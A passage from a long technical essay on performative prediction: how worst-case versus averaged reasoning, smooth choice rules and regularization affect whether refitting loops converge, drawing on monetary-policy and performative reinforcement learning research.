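In a symmetric set, every Δ has an opposite −Δ, so the middle term averages to zero. For the sets they study, the last term averages to a multiple of ‖β‖², and the result is exactly ridge regression. If each entry may be off by up to ρ and there are N data points, the multiple is Nρ²/3. This set is a box, but averaging removes the influence of its corners. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the averaged version predicted new data better than the worst-case version. The equivalence with ridge regression fails for sets that are not symmetric.

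Averaging does not transfer directly to an agent choosing between actions. It works in regression because the loss is quadratic in the errors, so errors of opposite sign do not cancel completely. Expected reward is linear in the deviations, so averaging over a symmetric set leaves only the reward at the center, and the jump at g = 0 remains. To remove the jump, a robust optimizer needs either a rounded set or a penalty.

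### How evidence changes the set

In a refitting loop, new evidence can move the center of the set, change its radius or remove part of it. The first two can happen, for example, when the posterior is normal. Suppose that the agent has independent normal beliefs of equal width about the rewards of two actions, and guards against the smallest set that contains 95% of the posterior probability. This set is a disc because the posterior is round, so the designer does not have to choose the shape. Its radius is 1.73s, where s is the width of the agent's belief about the gap between the two rewards.

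The choice slope of this agent is at most 0.58/s. At the tie it is 0.20/s, compared with 0.40/s for a posterior sampler with the same belief. Once the estimated gap exceeds 1.73s, the robust agent always takes the action with the higher estimated reward. At that point, the sampler would still take the other action about 4% of the time.

As evidence accumulates, s falls and the disc shrinks. With the ℓ2 ball, this also changes the choice gradually, by at most 1/ρ per unit of change in the radius ρ. At a gap of 0.1, reducing ρ from 0.2 to 0.19 raises the probability of the better action from 0.69 to 0.70, and the probability reaches 1 when ρ falls to 0.1. However, the choice becomes more sensitive to the estimated gap as the set shrinks. A designer could prevent this by keeping the radius fixed, but the agent would then keep guarding against errors that the evidence has made very unlikely.

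Changing the radius gradually does not make behavior change gradually if the set has the wrong shape. With equal intervals, the radius has no effect on the choice. With the ℓ1 ball at a gap of 0.1, reducing ρ from 0.101 to 0.099 makes the agent switch from an even split to always choosing the option with the higher estimated reward, even though the estimates have not changed.

Xu and colleagues give a rule for how quickly the radius may shrink as data accumulates. With N data points and k features, the radius can fall towards zero as long as N × radius^(k + 1) still grows without limit. Under mild conditions, the robust regression then approaches the best possible weights. With ten features, the radius has to shrink more slowly than N^(−1/11), so a thousand times as much data reduces it by less than half. A worst-case method can therefore keep a substantial radius for a long time and still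 learn the best weights in the end. The condition is sufficient for their proof, but a faster schedule might also work.

The agent's behavior changes abruptly when it drops a hypothesis. Take the earlier example in which A has reward 1 under H₁, which has probability q, and B has reward 1 under H₂. Suppose the agent guards against every hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 5%. While both hypotheses remain in the set, it gets the best worst case by choosing A and B with equal probability, whatever the value of q. When q passes 0.95, the agent drops H₂, and its probability of choosing A jumps from 0.5 to 1. If the safe action worth 0.6 is available, the agent takes it until q passes 0.95, then switches to A.

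A similar problem arises if the agent assumes a maximum error for the proxy and keeps every reward gap consistent with all the proxies so far. Suppose that no proxy can be off by more than 0.2 and that the first two put the gap at 0.1 and 0.3. The true gap must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. A third proxy of 0.45 raises the lower limit to 0.25, and a small change in that proxy would move the limit only slightly. But a third proxy of 0.51 would leave no consistent gap, so the designer needs a rule for starting again, and that rule can create a jump.

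A price can replace the threshold. Instead of striking out unlikely hypotheses, let the adversary replace the probability q with any other probability q′, and charge it 1/λ times the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. For an agent that takes A with probability p, the worst case including the price is

−(1/λ) ln[q exp(−λp) + (1 − q) exp(−λ(1 − p))].

Maximizing this over p gives

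p = 1/2 + ln(q/(1 − q))/(2λ),

or the nearest limit if the result is below 0 or above 1. At λ = 3, the agent takes A with probability 0.5 when q is 0.5, 0.73 when q is 0.8, and 0.99 when q is 0.95. It becomes certain at q = 0.953, almost where the agent with the 5% threshold does, but it gets there without a jump. Its probability of taking A never changes by more than 3.7 times the change in q.

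## Adjustable actions: when uncertainty weakens the response and when it strengthens it

An agent that sets a price or an interest rate chooses from a continuous range. If its expected reward has enough curvature, the best setting changes gradually with its belief. How strongly the agent reacts is a separate question. Uncertainty can weaken or strengthen the reaction, depending on what the agent is uncertain about.

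### A dial with an uncertain effect

Suppose an agent wants to bring an outcome to a target y. Setting the dial to u produces the outcome bu, and the loss is the square of the miss, (y − bu)². If the agent knows b, it sets u = y/b and hits the target. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out what a policymaker should do when b is uncertain. If b has mean m and standard deviation v, the expected loss is

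(y − mu)² + v²u².

The first term is the squared average miss. The second is the variance of the outcome, which grows with the setting because the dial multiplies any error about b. The expected loss is lowest at

u = my/(m² + v²).

With m = 1, the best setting is y when v = 0, 0.8y when v = 0.5, and 0.5y when v = 1. In the last two cases, the agent accepts missing the target on average to make the outcome less variable.

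The slope of this response to the target is m/(m² + v²), which never exceeds 1/(2v) because m² + v² is at least 2mv. When v = 0, the slope is 1/m, which has no upper limit, so an agent with a weak dial has to turn it very far. At m = 0.1, an agent with v = 0 sets u = 10y, but an agent with v = 0.5 sets u = 0.38y. With uncertainty, the setting also changes smoothly with the estimate m, by at most |y|/v² per unit, even where m passes through zero and the agent starts turning the dial the other way.

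Uncertainty about something that only adds to the outcome does not weaken the response. Barlevy (2010) explains in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* that such uncertainty adds the same variability to the outcome at every setting, so it gives no reason to prefer a small one.

Brainard's result is consistent with the earlier finding that only the mean of the posterior over rewards matters. The averaged reward for a setting u is −(y − mu)² − v²u², which differs from the reward at the average value of b by the term −v²u². This term comes from uncertainty about b, and it weakens the response by raising the curvature of the averaged reward from 2m² to 2(m² + v²).

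### The worst case over an interval

Now suppose the agent knows only that b lies between m − w and m + w, and wants to make the largest possible miss as small as it can. Let m and y be positive. If b is at the low end, the outcome falls short by y − (m − w)u. If b is at the high end, the outcome overshoots by (m + w)u − y. Turning the dial up increases the overshoot, and as long as w is below m it also reduces the shortfall. The best setting makes the two equal, which gives

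u = y/m.

The agent would choose the same setting if it were certain that b = m. The width of the interval affects the largest miss, wy/m, but not the setting.

Once w exceeds m, b could be negative, and any setting other than zero could push the outcome away from the target. An agent that guards against the worst case therefore leaves the dial at zero and accepts a miss of y. Under averaging, the response weakens gradually as uncertainty grows, whereas under worst-case reasoning it stays at full strength until w exceeds m and then drops to zero.

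The worst-case setting also jumps here. If w stays at 0.5 and new evidence lowers m from 0.51 to 0.49, the setting falls from 1.96y to 0. An agent that averages over the interval, treating all values as equally likely, moves only from 1.49y to 1.51y. Randomizing does not help the worst-case agent as it did in the choice between two actions. The loss is convex in u, so for every b, the average of two settings does at least as well as a lottery between them. A penalty for turning the dial does remove the jump. If the agent adds 0.1u² to the squared miss, its setting is already down to 0.10y at m = 0.51, and it falls continuously to zero as m decreases.

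Barlevy solves this problem for intervals that need not be centered on the policymaker's estimate. The best setting is the target, y, divided by the midpoint of the interval, or zero if the sign of the effect is in doubt. Barlevy describes this as similar to Brainard's result, but here uncertainty can also strengthen the response. If the estimate is 1, the setting under certainty is y. An interval from 0.8 to 1.6 lowers it to 0.83y, while an interval from 0.4 to 1.2 raises it to 1.25y.

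### When a deviation may grow

A central bank's choice of short-term interest rate is an adjustable action, and economists have studied in detail how uncertainty should affect it. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that uncertainty about most parameters of the economy weakens the best response, but uncertainty about the persistence of inflation can strengthen it.

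In the model in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (Pinkwart, 2010), next period's inflation is the sum of a multiple of current inflation, a multiple of the output gap (the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain), and a random shock. Persistence is the coefficient on current inflation. The output gap depends on its own previous value and on the inflation-adjusted interest rate.

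A two-step example shows why persistence is different. An agent faces a deviation x and can reduce it to x − u at a cost of cu². Whatever is left is multiplied by an uncertain factor a before it does its damage, so the later loss is a²(x − u)². If a has mean 1 and standard deviation s, the average of a² is 1 + s², and the best correction is

u = (1 + s²)x/(c + 1 + s²).

With c = 1, the agent corrects 0.50x when s = 0, 0.56x when s = 0.5, and 0.67x when s = 1. Uncertainty is a reason to act early here because variance grows with the part of the deviation that the agent leaves uncorrected, rather than with use of the dial as in Brainard's problem. The slope stays below 1 however large s becomes, so the response can grow stronger without becoming abrupt.

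In this example, worst-case reasoning also strengthens the correction, and by more than averaging does. If a may be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the worst case is 1.5 and the agent corrects 0.69x. If the agent instead averages over the same interval, with all values equally likely, it corrects 0.52x.

If the correction carries no penalty, the agent removes the whole deviation whatever s is, so uncertainty has no effect. Pinkwart reports a similar condition in Söderström's model, where uncertainty strengthens the response only if the bank cares about output as well as inflation. A bank that cares only about inflation follows the certainty rule.

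Pinkwart traces this last result to a modeling choice. Söderström measures inflation as a deviation from its long-run average and assumes that persistence is independent of the shocks in the model written this way. If the two are instead independent in the original model, subtracting a positive average makes them correlated, and the bank then sets a higher interest rate even when inflation is on target. The correlation shifts the level of the interest rate, but not how much the rate changes with inflation.

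Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, reach a similar conclusion for the euro area. In their estimated model, the central bank should raise interest rates earlier when uncertainty about how wages and prices develop is high.

### Interest-rate rules for an uncertain economy

Much of this research uses a simple rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. The bank sets the interest rate to one coefficient times inflation plus another times the output gap, all measured from their normal levels. Taylor's coefficients, 1.5 and 0.5, roughly describe American policy at the time.

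Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, looked for the interest-rate rule coefficients that perform best in the worst case. They used a two-equation model of the American economy in which inflation and output depend only on the past. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, did the same in a model where households and firms look ahead. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, returned to the two-equation model with estimates of how wrong it was likely to be. The studies penalize interest-rate movements differently, so each worst-case rule should be compared with the rule that is optimal under certainty in the same study.

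| Study | What the bank allows for | Inflation coefficient | Output gap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onatski and Stock | Nothing (certainty) | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| | Worst mix of shocks and model errors | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| | Worst model errors that can vary over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Giannoni | Nothing (certainty) | 2.22 | 0.5 (fixed) |
| | Worst parameters within 95% confidence intervals | 8.29 | 0.5 (fixed) |
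| Onatski and Williams | Nothing (certainty) | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| | Average over models, weak prior | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| | Average over models, prior favoring stable ones | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| | Worst case over models | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Onatski and Stock say the reactions are strong because a central bank should most fear an economy that is unstable on its own and barely responds to interest rates. Only a forceful rule keeps inflation under control in such an economy. If the economy is close to the estimated model, the same rule makes it more volatile. Adding errors to the data on inflation and output made their strongest rule only slightly milder.

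Their rules became milder when they put more structure on the possible errors. For errors that stay constant over time, the inflation coefficient fell towards 1, the lowest value at which the estimated economy remains stable. They also proved that in a simpler model, where only output's effect on inflation is uncertain, every rule that is best under certainty already tolerates as much error as any rule can.

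In Giannoni's model, the central bank is unsure how strongly spending reacts to interest rates and how strongly inflation reacts to the output gap. The worst case is that both reactions are strong, because shocks then have their largest effect. Interest rates are also more effective in that case, but the bank dislikes moving them and so does not fully offset the shocks. The robust rule, which responds more strongly, reduces the largest loss from 3.30 to 3.02 but raises the loss at the estimated parameters from 2.28 to 2.46. *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni's follow-up, finds that stronger responses remain likely when the bank is also unsure about the shocks.

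The inflation coefficient almost quadruples, but Giannoni's figures for the estimated parameters imply that the standard deviation of the interest rate rises by only 19%, while that of inflation falls by 43%. The stronger rule keeps inflation closer to its target, so it has less to react to. If the range of possible parameters is wide enough, the best coefficient grows without limit, yet the interest rate never moves by more than the underlying shock.

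When a proxy is refitted, however, the coefficient matters. If the bank revised its measure of inflation up by 0.1 percentage points, the robust rule would raise the interest rate by 0.83 points before the economy had reacted, compared with 0.22 points under the certainty rule. A rule can therefore respond moderately to real disturbances but very steeply to a change in the measurement.

### Later studies that find caution

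Onatski and Williams found that, under a weak prior, strong reactions to the output gap would make many plausible versions of the economy unstable, so the best rule was more cautious than under certainty. They then chose a prior under which about 90% of the models were stable with Taylor's coefficients. The best rule became slightly stronger than the certainty rule, and the worst-case rule was almost identical to it.

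They attribute the strong reactions in earlier work mainly to very slow deviations, in which inflation drifts away for years. Their two-equation model describes short-run fluctuations, so they consider it a poor guide to such drifts. When they allowed only for deviations with periods of 6 to 32 quarters, the best rules reacted less, and the worst-case rule changed the most. In one of their examples, a rule designed to withstand any shocks of limited size becomes unstable after a small change in the model's parameters.

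Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy*, found a different weakness when they compared policies across several models of the euro area. The model with the highest losses largely determined the worst-case policy, and that policy was more sensitive to small changes in its own coefficients than a policy based on averaging.

These results do not restore caution as a general rule. In a speech (Federal Reserve, 2024), Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that gradualism is right in many circumstances, but that research has found kinds of uncertainty that do not call for it.

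### What carries over to uncertain rewards

Brainard's result applies to reward uncertainty when the agent does not know how strongly its dial affects what matters, but not when it is unsure only how much a goal counts. Suppose the loss is k(x − u)² + cu², where k is the importance of removing a deviation x and c is the importance of leaving the dial alone. Both weights enter the loss linearly, so an agent that minimizes expected loss uses only their means. If both means are 1, it sets u = 0.5x however uncertain it is about the weights.

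A worst-case agent, by contrast, sets u = 0.6x if k could be as high as 1.5. If c could be that high instead, it sets u = 0.4x, and if both could be, it returns to 0.5x. Guarding against the worst reward can therefore strengthen or weaken a response, depending on which goal the agent might be undervaluing.

The result about persistence concerns the environment rather than the reward, but it applies to any agent whose uncorrected errors may grow. It holds even when no one anticipates the agent's behavior, since the models of Söderström and of Onatski and Stock contain no forward-looking expectations.

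Giannoni's figures do depend on such expectations. Households and firms in that model know the bank's rule and believe the bank will follow it, so the promise of a strong reaction itself restrains inflation. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) describe the reverse problem. If people foresee a shock and expect a cautious response, they expect higher inflation, which lowers the real interest rate and undoes part of the bank's intended effect. An agent would face this problem if the people it affects could predict its policy and adjust in advance, as the loan applicants do when they know the weights. The problem would not arise for a robot crossing lava, because lava does not adjust to the robot's policy.

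## Whether the convergence condition is restored

The convergence guarantee requires the sensitivity ε to be below γ/β. Sampling or a suitable penalty keeps the choice slope finite, but ε also depends on how much the reward gap changes with the proxy and how much the data change with the choice. The product of all three slopes has to be small.

### The alternating example with smoother drivers

In the alternating example, which has squared loss, replace the drivers who maximize exactly with drivers who choose more smoothly. Let θ again be the estimated quality of the side road, and let the main road be worth 1/2, so that the main road leads by g = 1/2 − θ. If the share p(g) of drivers takes the main road, let the measured quality of the side road also be p(g), since the side road is better when it is emptier. Refitting then replaces θ by

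p(1/2 − θ).

The gap changes one for one with θ, and moving every driver from one road to the other changes the data by one unit. Sensitivity therefore equals the choice slope L. Under squared loss γ equals β, so the guarantee applies when L is below 1. Softmax has L = 1/(4τ), so it meets this condition when the temperature τ is above 1/4. Posterior sampling has L = 0.40/s, so it meets the condition when the belief width s is above 0.40. Each loop in the table starts at 0.8.

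| Choice rule | Slope L | Next five proxies | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35, 0.57, 0.46, 0.52, 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.18, 0.83, 0.16, 0.84, 0.15 | alternates between 0.145 and 0.855 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.05, 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | alternates between 0.007 and 0.993 |
| Posterior sampling, s = 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35, 0.57, 0.46, 0.52, 0.49 | 0.5 |
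| Posterior sampling, s = 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.16, 0.87, 0.11, 0.90, 0.09 | alternates between 0.08 and 0.92 |

The proxy 1/2 is stable in every row, because drivers split evenly at a tie. But when the slope at 1/2 is above 1, refitting pushes the proxy away from it. At τ = 0.2, a proxy of 0.51 becomes 0.488 and then 0.516. The distance from 1/2 grows by about a quarter each round, until the proxy reaches the flatter parts of the softmax curve and settles into a cycle. Smooth behavior creates a stable point that the original example lacked, but refitting does not converge to it when the slope is above 1. At exactly τ = 1/4, refitting converges, but so slowly that the proxy is about 0.06 away from 1/2 after 100 rounds.

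For a robust optimizer that guards against a disc of rewards with radius ρ, the largest slope is 1/ρ, so the guarantee requires a radius above 1, although any radius above 1/2 is enough in this example. At ρ = 0.4, the result depends on the starting point. The slope at the tie is only 0.88, so a loop that starts at 0.7 converges to 1/2. A loop that starts at 0.8 reaches the steeper part of the curve, where the agent is almost certain, and alternates between 0 and 1 from the fifth refit on. Testing such an agent near the tie would not reveal this alternation.

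### When the proxy is the payoff and when it is evidence

The table keeps the width of the belief fixed, but an agent's belief narrows as it learns. Whether this helps or harms convergence depends on the role of the proxy.

Suppose first that the agent's payoff is the proxy, but the agent only partly understands how the proxy is computed, like a loan applicant who does not know the exact scoring formula. The agent's belief is centered on the current proxy and has width s. A refit shifts the center by as much as it shifts the proxy, so the slope is 0.40/s. If experience with the scoring reduces the width to 1/√n in round n, the slope exceeds 1 from the seventh round on. Starting at 0.8, the proxy comes within 0.03 of 1/2 by the sixth round, then moves away again, and by the twentieth round it alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98. The agent's behavior was smooth because the agent did not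 fully know its payoff, and a more capable agent would probably lose that smoothness sooner.

Now suppose that the proxy is only one more piece of evidence about a fixed reward. Each refit then moves the mean of the belief by the fraction K of the surprise. Multiplying K by the slope of posterior sampling under the updated belief gives

0.40 · s/(σ√(s² + σ²)),

where s is the width of the belief before the refit and σ is the evidence noise. This is always below 0.40/σ, so a σ above 0.40 satisfies the condition from the first refit, whatever the agent believed before. If the belief rests on n earlier proxies with independent errors, the slope is 0.40/(σ√(n + 1)). The choice becomes steeper as the belief narrows, but each refit also moves the belief less, and the second effect is stronger.

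With σ = 0.1 and no other prior knowledge, the slope is 4 at the first proxy and falls below 1 at the sixteenth. The loop settles sooner than that. If the first proxy is 0.8, the next ones are 0.001, 0.92, 0.10, 0.81, 0.27, 0.65, 0.42, 0.54 and 0.49. The basic theorem does not cover this agent because it has a memory, but here the memory helps, since averaging in the earlier proxies limits how far each new one moves the belief.

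Averaging alone does not restore the convergence condition, because the drivers who maximized the mean of all their measurements had the same memory and still kept switching roads. After n measurements, if their average is within 1/(2n) of 1/2, where the roads tie, the next measurement moves it to the other side. The belief moves less and less, but the slope from belief to action is infinite at the tie, so the product of the belief's sensitivity and that slope is infinite too. In this example, belief and behavior both converge only if the agent treats the proxy as evidence and also chooses smoothly.

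Even then, the small slope describes the response to a single refit, and the effects accumulate if successive refits all push in the same direction. Suppose a bus line's service improves as more people use it, and its measured quality equals the share of travelers who choose it over an alternative worth 1/2. With σ = 1, the slope for a single refit never exceeds 0.40. If the first proxy is 0.6, the next few are about 0.54, but the proxies climb towards 1 as the belief narrows. If the first proxy is 0.4, they fall towards 0. The loop converges in both cases, but to different points, whereas the basic theorem guarantees a single stable point.

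### Smoothing the refitter

The condition requires ε to be less than γ/β, so the owner of the proxy can also satisfy it by raising γ, without changing the agents that respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) does this for a learner that refits a whole policy. In each round the learner deploys a policy, the environment's rewards and the probabilities of moving between situations change in response, and the learner computes the best policy for the changed environment.

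They describe a policy by its discounted visit counts, here one for each action in each situation. Because total reward is linear in these counts, the learner's best policy can jump. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared counts. Let S be the number of situations, and let εᵣ and εₚ be the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transition probabilities to the visit counts. They prove that refitting converges if

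λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − δ)⁴.

For 10 situations, δ = 0.9, εᵣ = 0.01 and εₚ = 0.003, the required λ is about 645,000. If there are four actions and the rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, while the penalty is at least 800,000. The visit counts add up to 10, and in any given environment the rewards could shift them by a distance of only about 0.00001. A learner with this penalty would converge because its rewards have almost no effect on its behavior.

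Much of this requirement comes from the method of proof. When the transition probabilities change, so does the set of visit counts that policies can achieve, and the argument of Perdomo and colleagues does not apply directly. Mandal and colleagues instead work with the dual problem, whose variables are multipliers on the constraints, and bound the change in those multipliers. If only the rewards react, the set of achievable counts stays fixed and the argument of Perdomo and colleagues applies. A change in the counts then changes the gradient by at most εᵣ times as much, and the curvature is λ, so any λ above εᵣ is enough. In this example, λ only has to exceed 0.01, whereas the general formula would still require 76,000.

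*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) lowers the required λ and extends the result to environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. If each combination of situation and action is its own feature, the theorem requires a λ of only about 0.3 in the same example. However, it also requires the environment itself to respond smoothly, with εₚ below about 0.0036, and no penalty on the learner can relax this limit.

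They apply the theorem to a game in which a second agent responds to the learner by softmax. Their bound on the environment's sensitivity is proportional to that agent's inverse temperature, 1/τ. If the second agent has two actions, it would need a temperature of about 900,000 to keep the bound below 0.0036, which would make its choices practically random. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of responding agents. The true sensitivity may be far smaller, so the calculation shows only that these bounds can guarantee little about a capable responder, not whether a particular loop would fail.

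Experiments by Mandal and colleagues suggest that the bounds are pessimistic. In their grid world, a learner chooses the direction in which a shared figure moves towards a goal, and other agents can overrule it for a penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for an ordinary step and 0.5 for a bad square. The other agents plan on slightly altered versions of the grid and choose their responses by softmax. With λ = 1, refitting failed to converge when the softmax temperature was 0.005, the lowest value tested. At a temperature of 0.1, it converged only when λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it converge faster. Convergence thus depended on the smoothness of both the learner and the other agents. The theorem makes the learner smooth by design but only assumes that the environment is smooth, which Mandal and colleagues motivate by supposing that the other agents respond smoothly.

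*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment adapt over several rounds and requires a penalty of comparable size, up to constants and the sensitivity terms.

Convergence under a penalty can also mean that the learner stays where it began. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests refitting in an environment with five situations and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it. The learner has an entropy penalty with τ = 0.5 and starts with a uniform policy, which chooses all actions equally often. All rewards are then 0.25, so the uniform policy is optimal for the environment it produces, and refitting never changes it. A policy that always took the same action would earn 1 per step, while the uniform policy is worth only 0.94 even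 with the entropy term included.

### Refitting against the worst case

The owner of the proxy can also make the refit robust. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this by choosing, in each round, the proxy with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of data distributions around the observed one. This differs from an agent that guards against a set of rewards, because the uncertainty here is about the data.

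For suitable sets, the worst case equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the proxy. If the penalty has curvature c, the proof of the basic theorem works with γ + c in place of γ, and refitting converges if

ε < (γ + c)/β.

The original loss needs no curvature if the penalty has some. For logistic regression and one such set of radius ρ, the penalty is ρ times the sum of the squared weights, plus a constant, so c is 2ρ. In the simulated bank of Perdomo and colleagues, a radius of 0.1 would raise the threshold for ε from at most 0.027 to at most 0.127.

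Jia and colleagues repeated the credit-scoring simulation with this method. Robust refitting converged faster than ordinary refitting and took a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but it still diverged when they reacted strongly. They also trained both versions on 200 applicants and tested them on about 3,600 others. The robust version had little advantage when reactions were weak but did consistently better when they were strong.

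As with sets of rewards, the shape of the set determines whether there is any curvature. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) gives an example where the loss is θz, the data z are normal with standard deviation σ, and the set contains all distributions within KL divergence ρ of that normal distribution. The penalty is then σ√(2ρ)|θ|, which has a corner at zero and no curvature anywhere else.

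Xue and Sun use the penalty to find a proxy that performs well when the owner's model of people's reactions is wrong, but they do not study refitting in this example. The same penalty can be applied to the earlier example with a linear loss and a mean outcome of εθ, where ordinary refitting makes θ alternate between −1 and 1. If reactions are weak enough that ε is less than σ√(2ρ), the first robust refit sets θ to 0, where it stays. If ε is greater, θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1.

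### Finding a stable point when the response is steep

When εβ/γ is above 1, a stable point may still exist, as in the second row of the table. Perhaps a better algorithm than refitting could find it, and then agents would only have to be smooth enough for the point to exist.

With a single parameter θ, the owner can find a stable point however steep the response is. Suppose that θ lies between 0 and 1 and that its refitted value changes continuously with its deployed value. If refitting raises θ, some stable point lies above the deployed value, and if refitting lowers θ, some stable point lies below it. The owner can therefore deploy the midpoint of the remaining interval, see which way refitting moves θ, and keep the half in that direction. Ten deployments locate a stable point to within 0.001.

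This does not carry over to many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is sufficiently above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm.

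The accuracy the owner demands determines how far above 1 the ratio has to be. Let a be the largest first-order improvement still available at the approximately stable point. The problem is hard for ratios up to 1 + a/0.0147, which is 1.07 when a = 0.001. Hard cases exist even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the proxy.

The proof starts from the hard problem of finding a fixed point of a map T, meaning a point that T leaves unchanged. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a distribution map whose refit moves the proxy only a small fraction of the way towards T. The refit has the same fixed points as T, but it changes at most slightly faster than the proxy. The fixed point must then be located more precisely, because a point that moves only slightly under refitting can move much further under T. The hard cases therefore get closer to a ratio of 1 as the required accuracy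 increases.

A second result is that an algorithm that can learn about the environment only by deploying proxies and seeing what refitting returns needs a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed accuracy. This result does not rest on any unproven assumption about computation.

Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for ratios just above 1. If the ratio is at most 1 + a, the algorithm finds a point with an error of order a^(1/4). They also note that ordinary refitting slows down as the ratio approaches 1 from below. These hardness results all concern the worst case, so a particular proxy with many parameters may still have a stable point that is easy to find. It is still an open question how hard it is to find a stable point in ordinary strategic classification, in which applicants change their features to pass a known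 rule.

These results make the size of the slope more important. Agents that respond continuously can give a loop a stable point, but no general method reliably finds it if the response is steep and the proxy has many parameters. One can always raise γ until the ratio falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this extra penalty can remove the meaningful equilibria. The learner that needed a λ of 645,000 is an extreme case.

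### Mixtures of proxies

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by having the owner deploy a proxy drawn at random from a list, rather than search for a single stable proxy. The mixture is stable if no single proxy would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produces. Their result holds without a bound on sensitivity, even when the distribution map is discontinuous, so the agents can be exact maximizers.

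The list comes from a no-regret algorithm, which chooses a proxy in each round and then receives that round's loss function. Its average loss approaches that of the best fixed proxy in hindsight for any sequence of loss functions, including one that depends on its own choices. If each round's data come from the proxy just deployed, low regret means that no fixed proxy would have done much better on the data the sequence produced. The definition of a stable mixture is nearly the same, but uses averages in place of the sampled data, and the difference is zero in expectation.

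Ordinary refitting, which uses only the latest data, does not have this property. In the alternating example with exact maximizers, its loss is 1 in every round, while a fixed proxy of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4 on the same data. But refitting on all past data is a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses. If the first proxy is 0.8, this method then deploys 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Its average loss approaches 1/4, the lowest that any fixed proxy could have had. For this loss function, Farina and Perdomo's bound implies that the average loss exceeds that of the best fixed proxy by at most (1 + ln T)/T after T rounds, or 0.008 after 1,000.

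However, the data never settle. A proxy of 1/2 produces an outcome of 0 and a proxy below 1/2 produces 1, so all the drivers still change roads every round. Softmax drivers at τ = 0.1 have a slope of 2.5, which made the proxy alternate under ordinary refitting. When the proxy is refitted on all past data instead, it moves from 0.8 to 0.05, 0.52, 0.497 and 0.4996, and the traffic settles at an even split. In this example, averaging over past data is enough to make the proxy converge, but the behavior converges only if the agents are smooth.

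Mixtures also help where the basic theorem's condition is hardest to meet. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to several owners whose proxies affect each other's data, such as competing navigation services. An earlier guarantee for this case requires the square root of the sum of the squared ratios εβ/γ to be below 1, so four services with a ratio of 1/2 each already fail it. With no-regret algorithms, the guarantee holds regardless of the number of services or the strength of the reactions. Farina and Perdomo also let the data depend on all previously deployed proxies, which covers agents that remember earlier refits. The guarantee is then about the sequence of deployments, because data that depend on the past need not approach a limit.

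With this guarantee, the owner therefore doesn't need smooth agents if they only want to be sure that no fixed proxy would fit the resulting data better. But the guarantee does not ensure that the mixture has good consequences. Farina and Perdomo cite examples in which a stable proxy has the worst loss of all proxies on the data it produces.

An owner may also need a single proxy. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study predictors that give a set of possible answers, such as "will repay" or "will repay or default", with a guarantee that the set contains the true answer with, say, 90% probability. They want this guarantee to hold for the data that a single stable predictor produces. They prove that if sensitivity, measured in total variation distance, can be 1 or more, no method with limited data can ensure this in every environment without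 sometimes giving the useless set of all answers.

Their proof compares two environments, one where the probability of a positive outcome is slightly above the deployed prediction θ and one where it is slightly below. Refitting slowly raises θ almost to 1 in the first environment and lowers it almost to 0 in the second. The stable points are therefore far apart, but at any given θ the environments produce nearly the same data, so a limited sample is not enough to distinguish them reliably.

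If the sensitivity L is below 1, the promise is achievable, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². In the side road example, if each data point is one driver's choice, L is again the choice slope. Softmax drivers with a temperature of 0.5 would require about 4 times as much data as drivers who do not react, and those with a temperature of 0.28 almost 100 times as much.

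## What smooth behavior costs in performance

An agent that responds smoothly sometimes takes an action it rates lower than another available action. The smaller the choice slope L has to be for the loop to converge, the more reward the agent loses this way, and no choice rule can avoid the loss entirely.

### The least an agent must give up

Suppose an agent chooses the first of two actions with probability p(g), where g is the first action's estimated reward minus the second's. When g is positive, the agent's shortfall in expected reward, compared with always choosing the first action, is g(1 − p(g)). An exact maximizer has no shortfall for any value of g.

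Now suppose that the choice slope is at most L. At a tie, at least one of the actions has a probability of 1/2 or less. Let that be the first action. If it then gains a lead of g, its probability can rise to at most 1/2 + Lg, so the shortfall is at least

g(1/2 − Lg).

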